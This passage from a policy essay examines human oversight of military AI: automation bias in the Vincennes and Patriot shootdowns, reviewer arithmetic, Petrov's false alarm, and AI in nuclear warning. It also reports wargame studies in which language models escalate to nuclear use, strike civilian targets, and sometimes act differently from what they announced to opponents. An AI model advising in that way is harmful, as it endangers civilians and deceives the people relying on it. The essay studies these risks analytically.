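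The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on these warnings without checking the screen in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time and had less than a minute to decide. Military doctors who studied the crew thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the second sailor's perception. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive.

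The crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data that some of them misread and others never looked at. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but nobody on the ship considered a machine's advice and rejected it.

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the software was wrong and people trusted it. Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a detailed account. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, had warned about its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

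The software classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the unit's radar, and the unit fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody could check again before each shot. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's sensor found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The additional human step failed because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do.

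The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the crews faced nine real ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to endanger a friendly crew eventually. The electronic signals meant to identify friendly aircraft also worked very poorly. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had faded.

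A general order to trust computers more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot crews even readier to fire. Both crews needed to check what they were told about an aircraft against other evidence. On the Vincennes, that evidence was on a screen in front of the officer, but Patriot batteries often had little of it because their links to other radars and headquarters were weak. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) places much of the responsibility on senior procurement officials and contractors, because their choices about software development shaped both accidents. For example, the large shared screens on the Vincennes could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci afterwards promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

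### How much a reviewer helps

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Without a reviewer, the force makes 50 wrong attacks. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces this to 25. But reviewers also reject correct nominations. If this one rejects 10 percent of the 950 correct nominations, the force loses 95 real targets.

That is almost four lost targets for every wrong attack prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the targets. A bunker will still be there after another check, but a rocket launcher may fire and kill people before the force finds it again.

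Suppose the reviewer is tired and catches only 10 percent of the errors, while still rejecting 10 percent of the sound nominations. The force makes 45 wrong attacks and still loses 95 real targets. Because the reviewer rejects good and bad nominations at the same rate, the force would do equally well by rejecting every tenth name unread. In practice, a tired reviewer may approve more of everything. The last row of the table shows one who rejects only 2 percent of the sound nominations.

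| Reviewer | Wrong attacks | Real targets lost | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0 percent |
| Alert | 25 | 95 | 2.8 percent |
| Tired, rejects a tenth of everything | 45 | 95 | 5.0 percent |
| Tired, approves nearly everything | 45 | 19 | 4.6 percent |

The last three of the four arrangements would let a government say that a person approved every strike. To know whether that approval is a meaningful check, an outsider would need both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of sound nominations they reject. The overall rejection rate is not enough, because it differs little between the alert reviewer, who rejects 12 percent of nominations, and the first tired one, who rejects 10 percent.

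A second reviewer can catch only the mistakes that the files give some clue to. If that person caught half of the remaining 25 errors, only 12 or 13 wrong attacks would go ahead. But suppose the files contain a clue in only 30 of the 50 wrong cases, and the first reviewer has already found 25 of those. A second person reading the same files can then find at most five more. At least 20 wrong attacks will go ahead however many people read the files, and each new reader may reject more real targets.

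A second reviewer may also look less carefully, knowing that a colleague has already approved the file. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes was supposed to check the sailors' reports, but he repeated them to the captain. A reviewer with a new photograph or an up-to-date map could catch some of the 20 errors that don't show in the files.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Training** has some support from the West Point results, but the experiment compared cadets with civilians and did not randomly assign anyone to training. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley welcomes this, but says the total amount of training has not grown substantially and still falls short of what such a complex job needs. One general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by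 one minute of panic", and Hawley also doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system for long periods.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** is promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may seem. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own participants had to answer before the robot gave its opinion, and they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. An early answer could still be useful if the military records it, because a disagreement between the analyst and the software could then trigger a search for new evidence before anyone changes their mind.

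**Independent verification** has the best support as a way to catch the machine's mistakes. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people question the output and verify it themselves. Explanations from the software are a poor substitute because they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

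People may not look at other evidence even when they have it. The pilots in the simulators had working instruments, and the officer on the Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him. A targeting procedure would therefore have to require the reviewer to examine a separate source and write down what it shows before the software allows approval. For the school in Minab, that could have meant describing what was in the yard in the latest satellite image.

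## False alarms and misread intentions: what AI could change in a crisis

Like people who review targets, officers who watch for missile attacks must decide whether to believe a machine's report. But the officers may have only minutes to decide, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

A war that neither government wants can start in at least three ways:

- **A false warning:** a warning system reports an attack that is not happening.
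- **A misread move:** a government takes something real, such as an exercise, for the start of an attack.
- **Fear of losing the chance to respond:** leaders believe an enemy is about to destroy their weapons, so they fire while they still can.

A false warning is more dangerous when an enemy's troops are already moving, because leaders are more likely to believe it, and when they expect to lose their missiles within minutes, because they have little time to check it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a CNA study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) assume that nuclear weapons are most likely to be used after a major conventional war has begun. If so, warning systems will face their hardest test during a war, when leaders already fear a nuclear attack.

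### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow. The system gave the alert its highest confidence level, and procedure required Petrov to report an attack at once. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) recounts that he instead called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

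Petrov's doubts came from outside the satellite data. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) reports that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He later spoke of a gut feeling and of not wanting to be the one who started a third world war.

Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have launched a strike if he had reported an attack, though Nazir and Imtiaz think it almost certain. More senior people would still have had to decide, and some of them might have shared his doubts. But they would have had less time, and the officer closest to the data would have told them the attack was real.

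Oko did not use machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes two ways AI could prevent a future officer from stepping in as Petrov did. A government that trusts its software might remove the watch officers, or keep officers who assume the software is right. Petrov also knew something about how his system worked. An officer who receives a 94 percent probability of attack from a program nobody can explain would find it harder to say what might have gone wrong.

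The case also supports improving the software, because a system that could distinguish sunlight from a rocket engine would not have raised the alarm.

### How much an alarm should change a person's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far an alarm should raise the estimated probability of an attack:

**P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)**

The vertical bar means "given". P(attack) is the base rate, and P(alarm) covers all alarms, true and false.

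In an invented example, a country checks its satellites regularly, and the probability that an attack is under way at any one check is 1 in 100,000. The satellites detect 99 percent of attacks. When there is no attack, they give a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1 percent of the alarms would be real attacks, even though the satellites are very accurate. In 10 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the satellites would detect 99 of them. They would also give about 10,000 false alarms, because there are so many more checks without an attack.

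A radar that is just as accurate as the first sensor but fails for unrelated reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors give an alarm, the probability of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91 percent. If the radar detects nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. AI could provide an independent check of this kind, which is valuable whether or not it confirms the alarm.

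The radar would add no information if the fault that caused the satellites' false alarms always affected it too. Both would then give the same 10,000 false alarms, and the probability would stay at about 1 percent, although two warnings would look like confirmation. Even a small overlap makes the second warning much less informative, as the table shows.

| Satellite false alarms that the radar repeats because of a shared fault | Probability of attack when both give an alarm |
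|---|---|
| None | 91 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 47 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 9 percent |
| All | 1 percent |

If just one in a hundred false alarms has a cause that affects both sensors, an alarm from both is more likely to be false than true. An AI program that analyses the same satellite data is therefore a much weaker check than one with its own sensors, and two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes. The United States already uses both satellites and radars, which detect missiles in different ways.

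AI could undo some of this separation by combining all the data in one place. In November 1979, a training tape loaded into an operational American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI program combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the exercise for a real attack. A realistic tape imitates every sensor at once, so agreement between them doesn't show that an attack is real. To catch the error, somebody would have had to check a source outside that computer, for example by calling the radar stations.

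A wrong base rate can mislead people too. Suppose that during a crisis a government puts the probability of an attack at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. A single satellite alarm then raises it to 91 percent, the same level that two independent alarms produced in peacetime. This is correct if the estimate of 1 in 100 is sound. But if the government reached that estimate by misreading an exercise, a routine false alarm would make an attack look very likely. McDonnell and colleagues describe how linked programs could cause this error. One program gives too much weight to routine movements of an adversary's nuclear forces, and another uses its output to warn leaders of an attack.

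Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less worried. In a paper published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he points out that American warning systems' processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. He thinks the risk of false alarms that AI would add is probably modest compared with the existing risk. He also sees a benefit in quickly adding intelligence about an adversary's readiness and patrols. This intelligence could expose a false alarm if the adversary's forces are behaving normally, but in a tense week it could make the same alarm more convincing.

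### Could AI give leaders more time?

McDonnell and colleagues list four areas in which AI could reduce nuclear risk:

- **Safety and control of weapons:** for example, finding faulty parts or detecting unusual activity around storage sites.
- **Survival of nuclear forces and communications:** for example, hiding weapons better or restoring contact after an attack, so that leaders have less reason to fire early.
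- **Longer decision time:** detecting preparations sooner, assessing an attack faster, or passing on orders more quickly.
- **De-escalation:** for example, warning that a planned exercise might cross an adversary's red line.

The list comes from earlier research and two expert workshops, not from trials. According to the study, any of these uses could instead increase the risk if implemented poorly. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) also argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk through better early warning and more resilient forces, if governments implement it properly.

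The case for giving leaders more time to decide starts with how quickly missiles arrive. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and some missiles launched from submarines arrive much sooner. Within that time, officers must assess the attack, leaders must confer, and forces must carry out any order, which takes another 5 to 15 minutes.

If the assessment takes 5 minutes and the order takes 10, leaders have 15 minutes left to decide. Software that cuts the assessment to 2 minutes gives them 18. But if officers then spend 4 minutes checking the software's answer, leaders have 14, a minute less than without the software.

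*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes this result as likely. Test scores measure a program's average accuracy, so an officer can't use them to tell whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Programs also make some errors that no person would make, and finding out why a program reached its conclusion can take a long time. Because the possible harm is so great, officers have to check every alarm.

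This argument is strong but incomplete. Officers already have to check alarms, so only the extra checking that AI requires counts against it, and they can do some of that while leaders are getting to the phone. There may also be little time to save, because satellites detect a launch within seconds. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, expects AI to make only incremental improvements to a system that is already fast.

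AI could save more time before a missile launch than after one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American spy plane photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials hearing about it. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could have helped shorten this delay. Analysts could still have spent a few minutes checking the photographs themselves, which would have used little of the time saved.

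Sending launch orders faster is less certain to help. If orders take 4 minutes instead of 10, a leader can spend 6 more minutes checking the warning before deciding. But if the leader decides as quickly as before, officers have 6 fewer minutes to discover a mistake and stop the launch.

The time limit also depends on policy. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute, contrasts them with France, which has no such policy, and with China and India, which usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A government whose submarines can retaliate days later does not have to decide within half an hour. Similarly, Lin argues that a country without missiles in silos would be less likely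 to start a war over a false alarm, whatever software it used, though he takes no position on whether to scrap them. Changing the forces or the launch policy could give leaders far more time than faster software could.

### Software that looks for a false alarm

Sankaran proposes using AI to slow leaders down. When an alert arrives, a program would search for evidence that no attack is happening and present it to the people who have to decide. Developers would train it on past false alarms and warning failures. Petrov reasoned in a similar way when he asked why anyone would attack with only five missiles.

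Such a program would be hard to test. In the invented example, about 99 percent of satellite alarms are false, so a program that called every alarm false would be right 99 percent of the time but useless. Testers would have to know how often it dismissed a real attack, and there are no real attacks to test it on. Past false alarms are not ideal training data either, because the known ones are few and had different causes. A program that had learned to recognise false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds might not recognise one caused by a training tape.

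The program would be safer if it gave officers facts they could quickly confirm instead of a verdict. It could report that the radars show nothing, that the apparent attack is oddly small, or that a training exercise is running on the same network. If the program found no signs of a false alarm, officers would have to remember that this does not prove the attack is real.

Nazir and Imtiaz discuss "default-to-delay", a related proposal for nuclear command systems to slow down automatically when they receive unusual data. This suits a country that can retaliate after being hit, but one that fears losing all its weapons would be more reluctant to adopt it, since an attacker might feed the system unusual data to gain time.

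### Training for an attack that has never happened

Nobody has launched nuclear missiles at another country's territory, so developers have to train attack-detection programs on simulations. Horowitz warns that this raises the risk of errors, while Long points out that the United States has data from watching earlier missile launches. Both are right, because they are describing different tasks. Developers can use test launches to train a program to recognise a rising missile, but not to recognise how a country behaves in the days before a nuclear war.

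The same event may also mean different things in peace and war. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a massive cyberattack. In peacetime it might look like grounds for nuclear retaliation, but after thousands of deaths in a conventional war it could be a de-escalation from bombing. A program trained only on peacetime data might miss the difference. It might also mistake a technical fault that cut contact with several sensors for an attack. People have no experience of nuclear war either, but they can ask what an enemy would gain from a strange-looking attack, as Petrov did.

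An adversary, or a third party hoping to start a war between others, could also deceive the software by feeding it false signals, known as spoofing, or by tampering with its training data. Spoofing could make the software report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one, so a program that looks for false alarms would be a tempting target.

Deception can also reach leaders without going through a warning system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) warns of faked recordings of political or military leaders and of disinformation meant to distort the signs that intelligence services watch for. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. They think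 such material could easily have prolonged the conflict. The episode shows how quickly fakes can spread, but Nazir and Imtiaz cite no decision that either government based on them, so it isn't evidence that fakes can fool a military command.

### Reading an adversary's moves

In 1983, the year of Petrov's alarm, NATO ran a large exercise, Able Archer, that simulated nuclear war. Parts of the Soviet armed forces went to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended not raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board, in a declassified report that Sankaran quotes, called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

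This case gives reason to doubt that more information always prevents war. Software that showed Perroots more of the Soviet alert might have persuaded him to raise readiness, which Soviet officers could have seen as confirmation of their fears. He needed to know why the Soviet forces were moving, which is harder to detect than the movement itself.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer write in a SIPRI paper that software can do well at predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but may fail when it has to infer thoughts and intentions from actions. They worry that confident assessments from such software could lead officials to misjudge an adversary. Language models that recommend actions are also a concern, because some have often escalated in simulated crises.

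Misreading is more likely because many forces have both nuclear and conventional roles. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire nuclear or conventional missiles, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A cyberattack meant to disrupt a conventional operation could therefore look like an attempt to disable a country's nuclear forces. Lin imagines an AI program with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the program could increase the risk of nuclear war without being part of any nuclear system.

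The de-escalation tool that McDonnell and colleagues suggest would avoid part of the difficulty by examining a country's own plans. It would compare a planned exercise, missile test or reconnaissance flight with what is known about an adversary's doctrine, and warn if the adversary might see it as a threat. Planners would have time to consider the warning, and a false one would usually lead them only to change an exercise. But the tool would need a good description of the adversary's red lines, which governments often keep vague on purpose.

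#### Forecasts in Afghanistan

Some evidence that software can predict attacks comes from Raven Sentry, a system that American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing in 2019. It used news reports, social media, commercial satellite images and records of past violence to estimate where insurgents would attack. Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College wrote in the Army journal *Parameters* in 2024 that the system was about 70 percent accurate by October 2020, which made it roughly as accurate as human analysts, and that it worked much faster. The project ended when American forces withdrew in 2021.

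Even if this means that attacks followed 70 of every 100 warnings, the other 30 were false alarms. That is acceptable when a warning leads to extra guards in a provincial town, and the guards may have prevented some of those 30 attacks. The developers also had many attacks to learn from and soon found out whether a forecast was right.

A forecast this good would be little help in predicting a very rare event. Suppose insurgents attack a typical district in one week out of five, and a warning raises the probability of an attack from 20 to 70 percent. Evidence of the same strength would raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 11,000. Raven Sentry is therefore a reason to expect useful forecasts in a long war with frequent attacks, but not to trust a forecast of nuclear war.

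In United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a forecast should include its reasons, its assumptions and an account of where the evidence is weakest. A diplomat who learns that a 70 percent forecast depends mainly on one report of troop movements knows to check that report.

#### Monitoring a ceasefire

Other software is meant to establish what has already happened. John Jaeger, head of the company Hala Systems, told a forum in Stockholm in 2025 that AI had supported ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that the systems analysed satellite images, combined data from different sources and used cryptographic verification, which can reveal whether somebody has altered a file.

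Monitoring of this kind could keep one side from misreading the other's actions, for example by showing that an explosion was an accident or that an airfield reported as destroyed was intact. Monitors usually have hours or days to compare sources, far longer than a missile warning allows. Jaeger's account comes from the supplier and includes no error rates or cases in which the monitoring stopped a violation from escalating. The monitoring would work only if both sides trusted the monitor.

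### When better surveillance makes war more likely

Nuclear powers deter each other partly through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers help preserve this ability because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by combining data from drones, satellites and underwater sensors. A government that expected to lose them might fire first in a crisis.

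The same software can reassure one side and frighten the other, which is a serious problem for selective acceleration. A program that tracks an adversary's mobile launchers can show that they are not preparing to fire, which could expose a false alarm. It also produces a list of their locations that could be used to attack them, and the adversary cannot know which use the other side intends.

Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make such an attack practical. An attacker would have to track the launchers simultaneously across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck travels 20 kilometres during a half-hour missile flight. At sea, an attacker would need very many sensors, better batteries and smaller electronics.

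The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying every launcher is about 60 percent against a force of 10, but only about 8 percent against a force of 50. This fits SIPRI's judgement that large, varied arsenals will probably stay relatively secure while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. SIPRI also thinks that China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to advanced American conventional weapons.

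A government may fear an adversary's military AI even when the danger is small, because it can count missiles from satellite images but cannot see how well the adversary's software finds submarines. Shanahan thinks the mere belief that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

A country that fears losing the chance to respond to an attack can also be led to automate its response, which makes false warnings more dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. If he is right, the countries that most need a person to question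 warnings, as Petrov did, may be the least willing to wait for that person's judgement.

Software can also make nuclear forces harder to destroy. McDonnell and colleagues suggest using it to plan decoys and concealment, defend communications against cyberattacks and reconnect them after damage. These uses seem safer than improving tracking, because a government that expects its weapons to survive has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

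### How much to trust the software

The experts disagree more about how governments are likely to behave than about the dangers. SIPRI's paper emphasises that speed, opaque software and automation bias can weaken human judgement before anyone reaches a nuclear decision. It suggests training operators to compare information from several sources and challenge the software's recommendations.

Horowitz accepts that these dangers are real, but argues that armed forces want reliable weapons that they can control, so they have good reasons not to automate warning completely. He expects trust in a new technology to be too high at first, then too low after disappointments, and finally closer to what the technology deserves. Too little trust is also harmful if officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. In missile warning, though, he thinks a little too much doubt might usefully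 protect against automation bias.

Lin judges each use of AI separately. He considers a use less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, civilian companies are pursuing something similar, people have time to review the results, and there is a clear way to tell whether the results are right. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI and somebody can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Deciding within minutes whether an attack is real is riskier because mistakes can have severe consequences, people have little time to review the results, and the damage is hard to limit.

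The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable in February 2026 with more than 60 participants, who did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer. They saw possible gains in monitoring and analysis, but their most consistent worry was speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The policy options that followed include testing people and software together under realistic conditions, and requiring a new review before a tool for a low-risk task is used for a more dangerous task.

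It isn't clear how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. The roundtable's report says AI is already part of some components. The two may define nuclear command differently. Long notes, for instance, that machine learning helps process the satellite images used for much American nuclear and conventional targeting.

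This uncertainty matters for the pledges that several nuclear powers have made to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Lin asks whether such pledges cover the assessment of early warnings or only the decision to launch. In a 2025 presentation, *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, he asks what would happen if an American president's only information came from screens driven by an AI model. The president would still make the final decision, but would have no independent way to question the warning. A phone line to the radar station crews would provide a way, if the crews could read their instruments without the same software.

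## What language models advise in simulated crises

Armed forces are also starting to use language models to suggest what a commander or leader should do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for such systems. The Pentagon wants one of them, Thunderforge, to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames, first for its commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence which options those people consider, so researchers have been testing what language models recommend in simulated crises.

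### How the experiments work

In the most common design, researchers write a crisis between invented countries and have a model play each country's leader. The model receives a description of its country and events so far, then picks from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear war. A program works out the consequences before the next turn. Afterwards, the researchers score the actions for escalation, meaning a move towards more dangerous forms of conflict.

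*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game in which eight countries choose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused it. Each action has an escalation score. Starting peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so it takes 30 rounds of peace talks to offset one nuclear strike. A high average can therefore come from a single extreme action or from constant minor hostility.

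Other researchers have the model act as an adviser and recommend one action in answer to a single question. This is less like a real crisis, but they can repeat the question thousands of times while changing one detail.

### The nuclear simulations of 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed new simulation. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and informed only the side whose action it had replaced.

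In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited nuclear strikes, for example on a battlefield. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident raised GPT-5.2's choice from a lower level. No model picked any of the eight options that gave something up, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

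King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 percent figure to nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. The second count may be too high, because it seems to include every game that reached the level of a tactical strike or higher on Payne's scale, which places a threat of all-out attack above a tactical strike. A model that jumped from conventional fighting straight to such a threat would then count as having used nuclear weapons even though it fired none.

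GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical use in every game with a deadline and won three quarters of them, whereas without one it reached that level in 17 percent of games and lost every game against another model. Tests without a deadline would have made it seem cautious. But Payne gave the deadline games different storylines, some with higher stakes, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

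Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested how eight models would advise real countries. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

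In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each advise a country in the last round of a game. The country had nuclear weapons ready, and its opponent had none. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. A launch guaranteed victory. In one version the country was going to win anyway, but GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

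GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached or recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Many turns, no deadline | 17 percent of games |
| Payne | Many turns, deadline | 100 percent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Touchent | One question, launch certain to win, in English | 100 percent of answers |

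Part of the gap arises because one result is a share of games and the others are shares of answers. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 percent of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The rest of the gap must come largely from differences in the situations. Calling GPT-5.2 a cautious or an aggressive adviser therefore makes little sense without describing the question and the conditions.

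### Choosing what to attack

Drinkall's October 2025 study deals more directly with the targeting decisions that kill civilians. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 90 simulated conflicts in three regions, and measured how often the models attacked civilian objects and the expected civilian deaths from each strike.

All three models chose to strike civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini chose 0.90. The average expected death toll of a strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If an adviser behaved the same way in a real war, a short test would make it look safer than it was.

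Drinkall says these results do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. But they show that an armed force partly decides how much risk to civilians it accepts when it chooses a model. A buyer could run the same test on every candidate model and each new version.

### The first results, and the comparison with experts

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author, said it was almost as if AI understood escalation but not de-escalation.

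Newer models fit that description less well. GPT-5.2 held back in Payne's games without a deadline, even when it lost as a result. Payne's models also predicted their opponents' moves from past behaviour, and sometimes misled those opponents. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once it escalated to nuclear levels, it went further than announced most of the time. Such a model might be better at explaining a rival's bluff, but its user would also have to consider whether its advice relied on deceiving the rival.

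In a rare direct comparison with people, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by changes in the scenario.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had such a comparison group. Experts might threaten nuclear force in 5 percent of the CSIS scenarios or in 25 percent, and until somebody asks them, nobody can say whether the models threaten it too often. Real crises are a poor substitute because few leaders have faced anything like Payne's games, and those leaders could not start again afterwards. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people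 would behave. This is a good reason not to use the games to forecast wars, but governments that plan to consult models need evidence of how those models behave.

### Why the advice changes

Panda and Reddie blame much of the escalation on the texts the models were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Far fewer texts explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

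In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the rules of the game cause escalation instead. In their simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the models set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, even after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

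They ran each version only a few times. Unlike the models in Payne's game, theirs had no set goals at first and did not choose actions from a list. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by running the same crisis in four versions, with and without a set goal and with and without a list of actions. The training texts could still matter when a goal is set, because a model told to win may draw on them for how to do so.

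Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" added to the list of options, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all kinds of scenario, most of the alternatives the models then proposed were close to a listed option with conditions attached. The list was therefore probably not the main influence on those answers, though it may matter more in a long game.

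Small changes in wording can have large effects. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the version it was already winning rose from 40 to 93 percent, although the prompt was already in English. The rate was 37 percent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese and the prompt stayed in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, with more than 108,000 recorded actions, and found that appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation.

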